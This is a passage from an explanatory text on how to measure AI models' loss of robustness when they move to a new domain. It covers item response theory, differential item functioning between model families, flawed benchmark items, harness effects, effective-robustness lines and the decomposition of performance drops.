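DIF can also occur between groups of models that take the same test in the same language. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, compared five model families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. They wanted to know whether small leaderboard differences depend on items that favour particular families.

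They split the models in half by publisher, so that no publisher's models helped choose the items used to score them. In one half, they estimated the models' abilities without using the family labels, then measured how much the families still differed on each item at equal estimated ability. They kept the half of the items with the smallest differences, weighted them to preserve the original mix of topics and difficulty levels, and used them to score the models in the other half. Then they swapped the halves and repeated the process.

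The overall rankings barely changed, with correlations to the full rankings between 0.900 and 0.948 on the five benchmarks. But the order reversed for many pairs of models from different families whose full scores were within one percentage point of each other.

| Benchmark | Near-ties reversed on low-DIF items | Near-ties reversed on random items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | 42.1% | 25.2% |
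| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The random items are a control, because any shorter test will reverse some near-ties. For each benchmark, Zheng and Yang drew 1,000 random sets that matched the low-DIF set in the number of items from each combination of topic and difficulty level. The table gives the median result. On four benchmarks, the low-DIF items reversed 16.9 to 28.6 percentage points more of the near-ties than random items did. On MMLU-Pro, the reversal rate was close to the 50% expected if the order were random.

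On WinoGrande, the low-DIF items reversed no more near-ties than random items did. Random items already reversed a third of them, so these near-ties were fragile whichever items the researchers chose. WinoGrande still has DIF, because its items tended to favour the same families in both halves of the publishers, as on the other benchmarks.

Family differences explain only part of the effect on the other four benchmarks. Near-ties between models from the same family also reversed about 10 points more often on low-DIF items than on random items, so choosing low-DIF items must change the test in other ways. The excess was 6.7 to 18.0 points larger for pairs from different families. When Zheng and Yang estimated abilities by another method, the excess for different-family pairs fell to between 7.5 and 23.1 points, but the pattern remained. No family benefited consistently across benchmarks.

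Moving to a new domain also changes the mix of items. If two models tie in the source domain and differ by one point in the target, this is weak evidence that one lost more robustness. Larger differences are stronger evidence, since only 2.5% to 4.2% of pairs of models from different families changed order in the study.

### When DIF is a second ability

An item with DIF may be perfectly sound. For example, a question about a loan may require both arithmetic and financial vocabulary:

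log-odds of success = arithmetic + vocabulary − difficulty

Suppose the loan question has a difficulty of 1. Two families of models both have an arithmetic ability of 1, but the first has a vocabulary ability of 1 and the second has 0. Their chances of success are then 73% and 50%. An analyst who estimates a single ability, mostly from arithmetic questions, will find that the loan question is 1 log-odds harder for the second family and may delete it as biased. Deleting every question of this kind would hide the second family's loss of robustness in finance.

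Whether to delete an item should depend on what the test is for. Someone who works in finance has to understand its vocabulary, so the loan question measures something relevant. If the difference came from a confusing translation of an arithmetic problem, deleting or rewriting the problem would make sense. Zheng and Yang don't recommend deleting high-DIF items, and they acknowledge that real differences in capability may cause some of the DIF they found.

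To reduce this problem, they allowed each model to have many abilities. They hid part of the data and found that predicting it well took 8 abilities on WinoGrande and 128 on BBH and MMLU. These abilities are statistical patterns rather than identified skills, and some may reflect quirks that related models share. Even so, a single ability predicts answers to individual questions less well than multiple abilities do.

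If a statistical model includes enough abilities, it can describe almost any difference between families as a difference in ability, leaving little DIF. We can't tell from the data alone whether ability or DIF is the right description, so testers need to decide in advance which abilities the test should measure.

Zheng and Yang asked two language models to compare 250 items that consistently showed high differential item functioning (DIF) with similar items that didn't. The models checked ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a question involved space or time, and none reliably distinguished the two sets. Subject specialists who read the items might notice finer differences.

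### Few models and related answers

Exams for people often have many test-takers, whereas AI benchmarks may have thousands of items but only tens or hundreds of models. Adding items makes the estimate of each model's ability more precise, but estimating an item's difficulty precisely takes more models.

In the one-parameter model, if every calibrating model has a 50% chance of solving an item, the margin of error on the item's difficulty is about ±0.8 log-odds with 25 models, ±0.4 with 100 and ±0.12 with 1,000. If the item is so easy that each model has a 98% chance, the margin is ±1.4 even with 100 models. Imprecise estimates can also bias a matched comparison, as they did with ImageNet-v2, and make the loss of robustness look too large.

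Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that asking the same model again can reduce the noise in its answers but doesn't add another test-taker. They suggest also using the probability a model assigns to the correct option, which contains more information than whether its answer was right. In their simulations, adding models with these probabilities improved the item estimates more efficiently than adding models with only right-or-wrong answers. But these probabilities aren't available for some commercial models, and models that reason before answering may have no directly comparable figure.

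The choice of software matters too. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four estimation methods on simulated data, for which the true values are known. The simulations covered 18,000 conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable item properties and rankings when there were few models or when abilities weren't normally distributed, as may happen if a benchmark has many small models, a few leading ones and little in between.

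Dhar and colleagues ran into a similar problem with real answers. They fitted the same data with two methods, one of which was a form of variational inference, a fast technique that Jiang and colleagues also tested. The two sets of difficulty estimates had an average correlation of 0.93 in the one-parameter model but −0.06 in the three-parameter model, where the estimates were essentially unrelated. Dhar and colleagues stopped using variational inference for the more complex models. With around 100 AI models, it seems safest to use the one-parameter model and check the results with a second method.

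The effective amount of data is smaller still when answers are related. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that independence at a given ability is a more doubtful assumption for some AI benchmarks. For example, a test may ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will probably miss them all. For n questions in groups of g, with a correlation of r between leftover errors within a group, the equivalent number of independent questions is:

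n ÷ (1 + (g − 1) × r)

With 500 questions in groups of five and a correlation of 0.3 within groups, the test is only as informative as about 227 independent questions. An analyst who ignores this correlation will report margins of error about a third too narrow. To check for it, the analyst can subtract each model's predicted chance of success from its result on each question and see whether the remainders are correlated within groups.

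Models can also be related. Fifty versions of one language model, each fine-tuned slightly differently, don't provide fifty independent pieces of evidence about an item's difficulty.

### Whether a test measures the same thing in every model

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether comparing models on one scale is justified. They mainly object to using human psychological tests on language models, but they also object to comparisons between models. Such comparisons require measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of giving each answer, whatever group they belong to.

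Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, which has 1,763 questions about law and 303 about chemistry, so a ten-point gain in law raises the average score nearly six times as much as a ten-point gain in chemistry. Training a model on legal questions will improve its score, but they consider it absurd to say that this increases its general intelligence. Developers fine-tune models on different data and to different degrees, so measurement invariance between models can't be taken for granted.

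They also ask which models would make a representative sample. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, listed about 4,500 models, but many derived from a very small number of pretrained models. A tester who calibrates on such a list will mostly learn which items are hard for those few models and the models derived from them.

Testers can check whether calibration applies to a particular model with a person-fit statistic, which measures how unusual the model's pattern of answers is. If a model solves many hard items and fails many easy ones, the difficulty estimates may not describe it well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses these statistics in an audit of more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, with answers from 192 language models. But an unusual pattern in a new domain may be the loss of robustness that the tester is looking for, so a poor fit is a reason to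 examine the model's errors rather than discard its results.

Researchers can test invariance item by item, and a test can be useful even if some items fail. This is the best reply to Sühr and colleagues. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI evaluation needs data on individual items, because this allows detailed diagnosis. The studies of translated tests and model families did this by finding items that behave differently between groups and measuring how much the rankings depended on them. Linking two domains requires enough sound anchors and a clear definition of the ability in question, but it doesn't require every item to be invariant or the test to measure general intelligence.

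Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models usefully, and they note that AI researchers can run experiments that psychologists can't. For example, researchers can fine-tune every model on the same task before comparing them, which reduces differences in preparation.

This reply works well for comparing models but less well for estimating how much robustness a model lost, because neither rankings nor item checks reveal a loss that all the models share.

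### Defective items that look hard

Models usually fail defective items, so calibration tends to place these among the hardest. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its model o3 didn't solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks:

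- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular details of the code and could reject correct solutions that did the job differently.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

One task was based on a change that had fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The task description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three. Models often fixed the described fault and still failed the task.

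OpenAI chose to audit tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A system that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best reported score at the time was 80.9%. Much of the benchmark's apparent remaining difficulty may therefore have come from faults in its tests.

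How a defective task affects the conclusion depends on where the difficulty estimates come from. If they come from models' answers, the task looks hard, and its difficulty seems to explain the models' failures. If they come from engineers' estimates of how long a repair should take, the same task may look easy, and the failures look like a loss of robustness.

Low discrimination is one statistical sign of a broken item, but contamination can hide it. For instance, only models that have seen the original solution are likely to pass the task with the unmentioned function name. If these are also the strongest models, the item looks difficult but excellent at separating strong models from weak ones. People still need to read suspicious items. In its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI used an automated pipeline to find likely flaws from the models' attempts and failure records.

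Mathematics benchmarks have similar flaws, even when experts write and check the questions. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, original problems from the research organization Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If correct reasoning could not lead to the accepted answer on a third of them, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67%.

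In June, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the 350 original FrontierMath problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). In Tier 4, the hardest level, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. A tester who had moved a model from an easier mathematics test to the old Tier 4 could have attributed some failures caused by these errors to the difficulty of research mathematics.

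Errors in a benchmark can lower some models' scores more than others. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two earlier faults, from January 2026, one in the grading and one in a problem's wording. Fixing the grading gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. After correcting the wording, Epoch AI ran the problem on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. A broken problem doesn't lower the score of a weak model that couldn't have solved it anyway, so defects in hard problems can make strong models look less robust than weak ones.

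### Test set-ups that look like difficulty

A score may also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools, manages its memory and limits how long it can work. The harness matters most for agentic tests, in which a model takes many steps to complete a task. The Stanford AIMS Lab says performance on these tests depends as much on the harness as on the model.

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 95% on a set of long tasks with a harness that keeps a summary of its earlier steps, and 60% with a harness that discards them. The 35-point gap comes from the harness, since the model and tasks are the same. But if a tester had used the first harness in one domain and the second in another, they could easily have mistaken a gap like this for greater difficulty or a loss of robustness. The harness can also distort difficulty calibration. If the calibrating models used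 a poor harness, the items will look too hard, and a model later tested with a better one will look more robust than it is.

Even on simple multiple-choice tests, estimated ability can depend on the evaluation procedure. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two public collections, one with the probabilities of the correct options and one with right-or-wrong answers, and found that estimated ability differed systematically between the two procedures. Models used as anchors between two tests therefore need to be run under the same conditions on both.

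The choice of harness depends on what the tester wants to know. To compare models, the tester should run them all with the same harness in both domains. To judge a product, the tester should use the harness its customers will use, and treat the model and harness as one system. If that system does worse in the new domain, running the same model there with a second harness can show whether the first harness caused the drop. For example, a harness that keeps only the last few pages of text might work well for short software repairs but lose essential facts in a long legal case. The drop in performance would be a real loss of robustness for the product, and better memory management might fix it without retraining the model.

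## Score patterns across many models and benchmarks

Calibrating items requires models' answers to individual questions, but developers often publish only average scores. With enough models, these averages still show how scores usually change from one domain to another. If most models that score 90% in the source domain score about 75% in the target, a model that falls from 90% to 60% has an unusual weakness there.

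### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned this comparison into a measure. They ran 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. For each of several new tests, they converted scores to log-odds and plotted each model's new score against its ImageNet score. They then fitted a straight line through the 78 standard models, which had trained on the usual ImageNet images without any special technique for robustness. A model's effective robustness is its height above this line:

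effective robustness = target score − expected target score

log-odds of expected target score = w × log-odds of source score + b

The fit determines w and b. In an invented example with w = 1 and b = −1.10, a model that scores 90% on the source is expected to score 75% on the target, and a model that scores 80% on the source is expected to score 57%. The table applies this line to models A, B and C from the earlier examples, and to two hypothetical models, here called D and E, that Taori and colleagues use to explain the idea.

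| Model | Source score | Target score | Expected target score | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| B | 80% | 57% | 57% | 0 |
| C | 90% | 60% | 75% | −15 |
| D | 80% | 75% | 57% | +18 |
| E | 90% | 76% | 75% | +1 |

E has the highest target score, but D kept far more of its ability than expected for a model that started at 80%.

This partly solves the problem of choosing between points and log-odds, because the tester can use the line to estimate from data how far a typical model falls from each starting score, instead of assuming it. But a model's distance from the line is still measured in points, and 5 points mean something different at 95% than at 50%, so comparisons are safest between models with similar source scores.

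On ImageNet-v2, the rebuilt ImageNet test, the line fitted the standard models almost perfectly. Most techniques meant to make classifiers robust didn't lift them above it. The main exceptions were some models trained on much more data. One trained on 11,000 classes was 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above. More data didn't always help, and a model trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line.

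A model can also be above the line without being useful. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that mixing a classifier's answers with random ones puts it above the line. If model A answers at random half the time on a test with ten classes, it scores 50% in the source domain and 42.5% in the target. The line in the example predicts 25% in the target for a model that scores 50% in the source, so this partly random version of A has an effective robustness of +17.5 percentage points.

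Taori and colleagues therefore also recommend measuring relative robustness, which is the target score with a technique minus the target score without it. For the damaged version of A, it is −32.5. The two measures also disagreed in real data. One test takes a classifier's worst result among neighbouring video frames. On this test, models trained to withstand tiny deliberate changes to images averaged 6.7 points above the line, but the training lowered the score of one common type of network by an average of 8.5 points.

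### How regular the line is

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models to find out how common such lines are. They used the probit scale, which gives results similar to log-odds. The table shows how much of the variation in target scores a straight line explained.

| Source and target | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a rebuilt version, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-v2 | 0.996 | 219 |
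| Satellite images to later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras to new cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras to new cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

The models included modern neural networks and much older methods, such as classifiers that copy the label of the most similar training image. On CIFAR-10.2, both kinds fell on the same line. Training a model for longer, or on more images from the same source, moved it along the line but not off it. A better source score therefore usually meant a better target score, so a better target score alone doesn't show that a developer has improved robustness.

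For some shifts, no line fitted the scores well. In one dataset, a system has to find tumours in tissue images from a hospital that wasn't in its training data and that stains and photographs tissue differently. Models that scored 95% on the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. A tester could still fit a line and calculate each model's effective robustness, but the expected score would mean little.

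Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor linear fit, with an R² of 0.44. When the noise had the same statistical structure as the images, R² rose to 0.93. Small details of a shift can determine whether the method works, so it helps to look at the plot before using the line.

### The drop that every model shares

The line includes any drop that all the models share. If every model in the example lost another 0.5 in log-odds, b would change from −1.10 to −1.60, but no model's effective robustness in log-odds would change. This is the identification problem described earlier. Effective robustness can rank models, but it can't show how much of their shared drop comes from difficulty and how much from lost robustness, so a model with an effective robustness of zero may still have lost a lot of robustness.

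Taori and colleagues argue that an ideal robust classifier would score about the same on ImageNet and ImageNet-v2, because people reviewed the labels and score about equally on both tests. This interpretation of the common drop depends on the human evidence, not on the line. It conflicts with the estimate by Engstrom and colleagues that less recognizable images account for most of the drop on ImageNet-v2. If that estimate is right, and such images are harder for any classifier, even a robust one should score lower on ImageNet-v2.

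Miller and colleagues examined the common drop using models that had trained on neither domain. The classes in CIFAR-10 also occur in ImageNet, so they tested ImageNet classifiers on the original and rebuilt CIFAR-10 images without further training. These classifiers had no obvious reason to do better on the originals. Their scores formed a separate line, which was closer to equal performance on the two tests but still showed a drop on the rebuilt images. Miller and colleagues infer that part of the usual drop comes from training on the source and part from the new images being harder for current methods.

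This inference is reasonable, but it relies on knowing what the models had trained on, which can't be learned from the scores. It would fail if the original CIFAR-10 images resembled ImageNet more than the rebuilt ones do. Testers of large language models would also struggle to find a model trained on neither domain.

The theory that Miller and colleagues offer for the line also allows for a shared loss. In their simplified model, the cases of two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions. Moving to the target domain multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ. It also separates the clouds by an extra amount, β, in a random new direction. Classifiers trained on the source know nothing about that direction, so it hardly affects their scores:

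probit of target score ≈ (α ÷ γ) × probit of source score

All linear classifiers trained on the source therefore fall close to one line. A classifier trained on the target could do better there because it could use the new direction. Miller and colleagues' simulation uses α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. With these values, if each cloud's centre starts 1 unit from the midpoint between them and the clouds have a standard deviation of 0.5, the best source-trained classifier scores 97.7% in the source and 91.9% in the target. The best target-trained classifier scores 95.7% in the target. The source-trained classifier's 5.8-point drop therefore consists of 2.0 points of added difficulty and 3.8 points of lost robustness, even though it is exactly on the line.

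### When the line misleads

Using a single line for all models assumes that one source test is a fair starting point for each of them. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNet-v2 as the target test. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the source test, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the source test was made from YFCC. This happened because each group had low scores on the source test from the other group's training data, so the line predicted low target scores for it too.

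They propose using both source tests at once, which turns the line into a plane:

log-odds of expected target score = w₁ × log-odds on first source + w₂ × log-odds on second source + b

In another comparison, the researchers combined models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or both, and used CIFAR-10.2 as the target test. When they predicted target scores from CIFAR-10 scores alone, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.91 points. Adding ImageNet scores to the prediction reduced that average to 0.56 points and cut the typical prediction error across all 148 models from 2.22 points to 0.95. The apparent advantage of models like CLIP, which learn from images and captions, also shrank when the researchers used several source tests.

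The correction may go too far if one of the source tests resembles the target. If both consist of sketches, for example, models that handle sketches well would score highly on both. The plane would then predict their high target scores, and the correction would remove their real advantage. Shi and colleagues assume that the training sources are close to each other compared with the target. This seems fair for collections of ordinary photographs, but it is harder to check for a language model whose training data nobody outside the company has seen.

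In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that on some datasets, models with higher source scores had lower target scores. High target performance sometimes required giving up some source performance. They warn that researchers who keep only the models with the best source scores will miss the best models for the target, and so will never see the inverse pattern.

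Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that errors in the training data, together with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to produce a negative correlation between models' accuracy in the original domain and their accuracy in a new one. Shortcuts can have the same effect. For example, a tumour detector might learn that a darker stain usually goes with cancer at one hospital. The more it relied on the stain, the better it could score at that hospital and the worse it could score at one that stains everything dark.

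Miller and colleagues conjectured a rising line only for particular pairs of datasets, and only for models trained in the ordinary way on the source. Their collection included many weak and half-trained models, so the lines they found are unlikely to come from discarding models with poor source scores. The inverse cases don't refute those lines, but they do mean a tester can't assume a rising line in a domain where nobody has checked for one.

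Models' scores can fit a line well even when the models fail on part of the target domain. In the following invented example, 90% of target cases are typical and 10% belong to a rare subgroup.

| Model | Source | Typical target cases | Subgroup | Whole target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 70% | 60% | 69% |
| Y | 90% | 82% | 45% | 78% |
| Z | 95% | 90% | 30% | 84% |

The overall scores rise with the source scores and lie almost on a straight line in log-odds. In the subgroup, however, model Z has the lowest score, even though it has the highest source score. If the subgroup consisted of patients with a rare skin condition, a hospital that chose model Z for its overall score would harm the patients who most needed a careful diagnosis.

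The obvious remedy is to plot important subgroups separately, though this doesn't always reveal a problem. In Miller and colleagues' study, the satellite-image results still fell very close to a line when the researchers scored each model on its worst region. The tester should define the subgroups before looking at the models' errors, since selecting cases by which models fail them can itself create a strange pattern. Taori and colleagues found this with ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that one network, a ResNet-50, had misclassified. Models weaker than that network scored close to chance, and scores rose steeply among stronger ones, so the plot bent sharply instead of forming a line.

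### One capability for many benchmarks

Effective robustness needs many models that have taken the same two tests. Results for current language models are more scattered, because each developer reports a different selection of benchmarks. The statistical framework of Ho and colleagues was designed for such data. It gives each model one number, its capability, and each benchmark two, a difficulty and a slope:

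log-odds of expected score = slope × (capability − difficulty)

The slope reflects how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. WinoGrande, the common-sense test that fixes the scale, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65, so their expected scores on WinoGrande are 83% and 93%. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, their expected scores would be 17% and 93%. The second benchmark separates these two models much better, but it would barely distinguish between models far below GPT-4 or between models far above GPT-5.

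The equation resembles item response theory, but the data are average scores instead of answers to single questions. The researchers had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of what they would have had if all 179 models had taken all 38 benchmarks. They fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by computer to bring the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones.

Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. An early model may have been tested only on easy benchmarks and a recent one only on hard ones, but models from the years between have often been tested on some of each. Their scores show how much harder the later benchmarks are, so the early and recent models can be placed on one scale. To strengthen these links between benchmarks, Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

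Weak overlap is a particular risk when a benchmark comes from a new domain. Suppose only two models have taken both a new legal benchmark and enough others to establish their capability, and both are 0.5 less capable in law than elsewhere. The fit will overestimate the legal benchmark's difficulty by about 0.5. A third model that is as capable in law as elsewhere will then seem unusually good at law.

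The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach with rescaled numbers, and Epoch AI updates it as new results arrive. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and draws on benchmarks of coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing.

A single capability number for each model predicts its benchmark scores fairly well. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Capability also predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so its predictions were worse than giving every model the average time horizon. A model's score in one domain can therefore be a poor predictor of its performance in another,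 even when its average over many domains is a good predictor.

### Reading a model's residuals

A residual is a model's actual score minus its expected score. It resembles effective robustness, except that the expectation comes from many benchmarks instead of one source test. Suppose a model's expected scores on three medical benchmarks, given its capability, are 78%, 70% and 61%, but its actual scores are 66%, 57% and 50%. Residuals of −12, −13 and −11 points on three separately built tests are a fairly strong sign that the model is weaker in medicine than other models of similar general capability.

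The tester should estimate the model's capability without the medical benchmarks and then predict the medical scores from that estimate. Otherwise the poor medical results lower the estimated capability, which lowers the expected scores and makes the weakness look smaller.

Even with this precaution, a negative residual doesn't establish a loss of robustness, because the model may have had extra training in another area. If four of the ten benchmarks used to estimate its capability are coding tests, and extra coding training raises its level on those four by 0.5, its estimated capability rises by about 0.2. Its expected medical scores rise too, so its medical residuals become negative even though it is as good at medicine as before.

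Real models show such profiles. As noted earlier, Claude models beat their expected scores in coding and fell short on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than expected on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimize for different things. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which two components explained most of the variation between scores. The first was close to general capability, and the second, which he named "Claudiness", combined strong coding with poor vision and mathematics.

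The test set-up is another possible cause. Epoch AI ran some of the evaluations itself in a consistent way, but took others from outside sources that generally didn't use the same agent software for every model. If a developer tested its own model on a medical benchmark with web search, and the other models were tested without it, that model would have a positive residual unrelated to medical knowledge. The only sure way to tell whether the set-up is the cause is to rerun the models under the same conditions.

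Residuals also depend on which benchmarks are in the collection. Ho and colleagues think theirs probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so "general capability" partly means ability in those subjects. They point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing any questions. In a collection weighted towards mathematics, a model that is good at mathematics and average at law would get a higher capability estimate and a worse legal residual. It seems sensible to repeat the analysis, leaving out one domain's benchmarks each time, and to trust a weakness only if it remains.

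### General and domain-specific abilities

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, estimate a general ability for each language model and a separate ability for each domain. This differs from residual analysis, in which differences between domains are errors in a model that gives each system a single number. They used the answers of 4,272 language models to 13,232 MMLU questions, with 56 of MMLU's academic subjects as the domains, and fitted a two-parameter IRT model in each subject.

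The general ability is the set of scores, one per language model, that is on average closest to the 56 sets of subject abilities. The fitting procedure also pulls each subject's abilities towards the general ability, with a strength chosen using held-out data. This helps with small subjects, where about 100 questions give only a rough estimate. Too strong a pull would erase real differences between subjects.

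The researchers measured the distance between a subject and the general ability on a scale from 0 to 1. Because they standardized all the abilities, the distance converts directly into a correlation, r:

distance = √(1 − r²)

The median distance was 0.106, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.99. For most subjects, a model's general ability is therefore nearly enough to predict its rank. The clearest exception was college mathematics, with a distance of 0.749 and a correlation of about 0.66. Abstract algebra, high school physics, high school mathematics, moral scenarios and global facts were also exceptions.

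Some of this closeness comes from the pull, so the distance of 0.000 for professional psychology shouldn't be taken literally. Some of the separation may be noise. On most questions in high school mathematics and abstract algebra, more than half of the models answered incorrectly, and the analysis makes no allowance for guessing on four-option questions. Guessing makes the order of the models partly random, which lowers the correlation with anything else. But several mathematical and physical subjects differ from the general ability in a similar direction, which chance alone would be unlikely to produce.

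When Xie and colleagues ignored the differences between subjects by forcing all 56 abilities to be equal, 271 models fell more than 1,000 places in the overall ranking. These models had done well on questions that the one-ability version treated as uninformative, for instance in law and elementary mathematics.

The researchers set the average ability in every subject to zero, so a loss of robustness shared by all the models would again count as difficulty. A low ability in a subject therefore means that a model is weak there compared with the others. The comparison group is also narrow, since about 98% of the models were community variants, mostly derived from a small set of related models.

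### Whether ability carries over between benchmarks

A general ability helps predict results in a new domain only if it carries over to that domain. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,612 checkpoints (saved versions) of small language models and 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. It used the probability that each checkpoint gave to the correct option, rather than recording only whether the answer was right.

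One study divided each benchmark into an easy and a hard part and estimated the models' abilities from the easy part alone. It then predicted how scores on the hard part would rise with the computing power used in training, using question difficulties calibrated earlier on other models. The predictions were generally close. The study also used ARC Easy as the easy part and ARC Challenge as the hard part. Both are sets of school science questions, and the ability estimates from the two sets had a correlation of 0.99.

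The abilities measured by most pairs of the ten benchmarks were highly correlated. The exception was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that are nearly all equally difficult and do little to distinguish better models from worse ones. Its low correlations may therefore reflect a poor test more than a separate ability. In a smaller experiment with 12 larger models, the correlation between the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition, was 0.80. That is lower than one might expect, though an estimate from 12 models is imprecise.

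The 0.99 correlation is less impressive than it looks because the checkpoints came from models with between 4 million and 1 billion parameters, at many stages of training. The largest and longest-trained ones will be better at almost everything, which produces a high correlation even if two models of equal size have very different strengths. Leading models are much closer to each other in general ability, so a tester comparing them should expect ability to carry over less reliably.

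Truong and colleagues recommend checking the correlation between two benchmarks before predicting one from the other, unless their designers built them to measure the same thing. If the correlation is strong enough, the tester can estimate a new model's ability from the source questions, predict its target score and compare the prediction with the actual score. An actual score 10 points below the prediction would suggest that the model transferred less of its ability to the new domain than the models used for calibration did. But any robustness those models lost in the new domain has already raised the estimated difficulty of the target questions, and these estimates may be wrong for a model tested under different conditions.

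## Explaining a drop by the mix of cases

A hospital that has bought a diagnostic system usually can't retrain it or compare it with hundreds of others, but it may have labelled cases from both the source and target domains. It can use these to estimate how much of a drop in performance comes from a change in the case mix, the proportions of easy and hard cases.

The model in the earlier example is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. It scores 88% in a source domain where 80% of cases are easy, and at the same success rates it would score 74% in a target domain where only 40% are easy. If its actual target score is 70%, then 14 points of the 18-point drop come from the change in the mix of cases, and 4 come from worse results on the same kinds of case.

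This split depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose the 70% comes from success rates of 94% on easy cases and 54% on hard ones. If the tester changes the success rates first and keeps the source's mix, the score falls from 88% to 86%, and the change of mix then accounts for 16 points instead of 14. Both orders are valid. They give different results because the model got worse mainly on hard cases, which lowers the score more where hard cases are common.

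### Comparing the domains on shared inputs

Real cases are rarely sorted into easy and hard. In census data, for example, a model's chance of error may vary with age, occupation and many other features at once. Cai and colleagues, whose employment example appeared earlier, developed a decomposition for such data. It compares the domains on an artificial population in which an input is common only if it is common in both domains, so there is no need to choose between the two orders.

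Let p(x) and q(x) be how common an input x is in the source and in the target. The shared population S contains each input in proportion to:

p(x) × q(x) ÷ (p(x) + q(x))

Let R_P(x) be the model's error rate on input x in the source, and R_Q(x) its error rate on the same input in the target. E_P, E_S and E_Q stand for averages over the source, shared and target inputs. The increase in error is then the sum of three terms:

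E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] (move from source inputs to shared inputs)
\+ E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P] (change the relation between input and outcome)
\+ E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] (move from shared inputs to target inputs)

The intermediate averages cancel, leaving the target error minus the source error. In the example above, easy cases make up 64% of the shared population, and the steps are as follows.

| Inputs | Success rates | Score | Points lost in this step |
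|---|---|---|---|
| Source, 80% easy | Source | 88.0% | – |
| Shared, 64% easy | Source | 82.4% | 5.6 |
| Shared, 64% easy | Target | 79.6% | 2.8 |
| Target, 40% easy | Target | 70.0% | 9.6 |

The changes in inputs account for 15.2 points of the drop, between the 14 and 16 points from the simpler calculations. Roughly speaking, the 5.6-point term reflects hard cases that the source also contained, and the 9.6-point term reflects cases more typical of the target. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between these two terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

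Nobody can collect data from the shared population, so the tester reweights the real cases to resemble it:

1. Train a separate classifier to tell from the inputs alone whether a case comes from the source or the target.
2. Weight each source case by its estimated probability of coming from the target, and each target case by its probability of coming from the source. (If the samples differ in size, the weights need a correction.)
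3. Calculate the model's weighted error rate in each domain, which gives the two middle rows of the table.
4. Subtract neighbouring rows.

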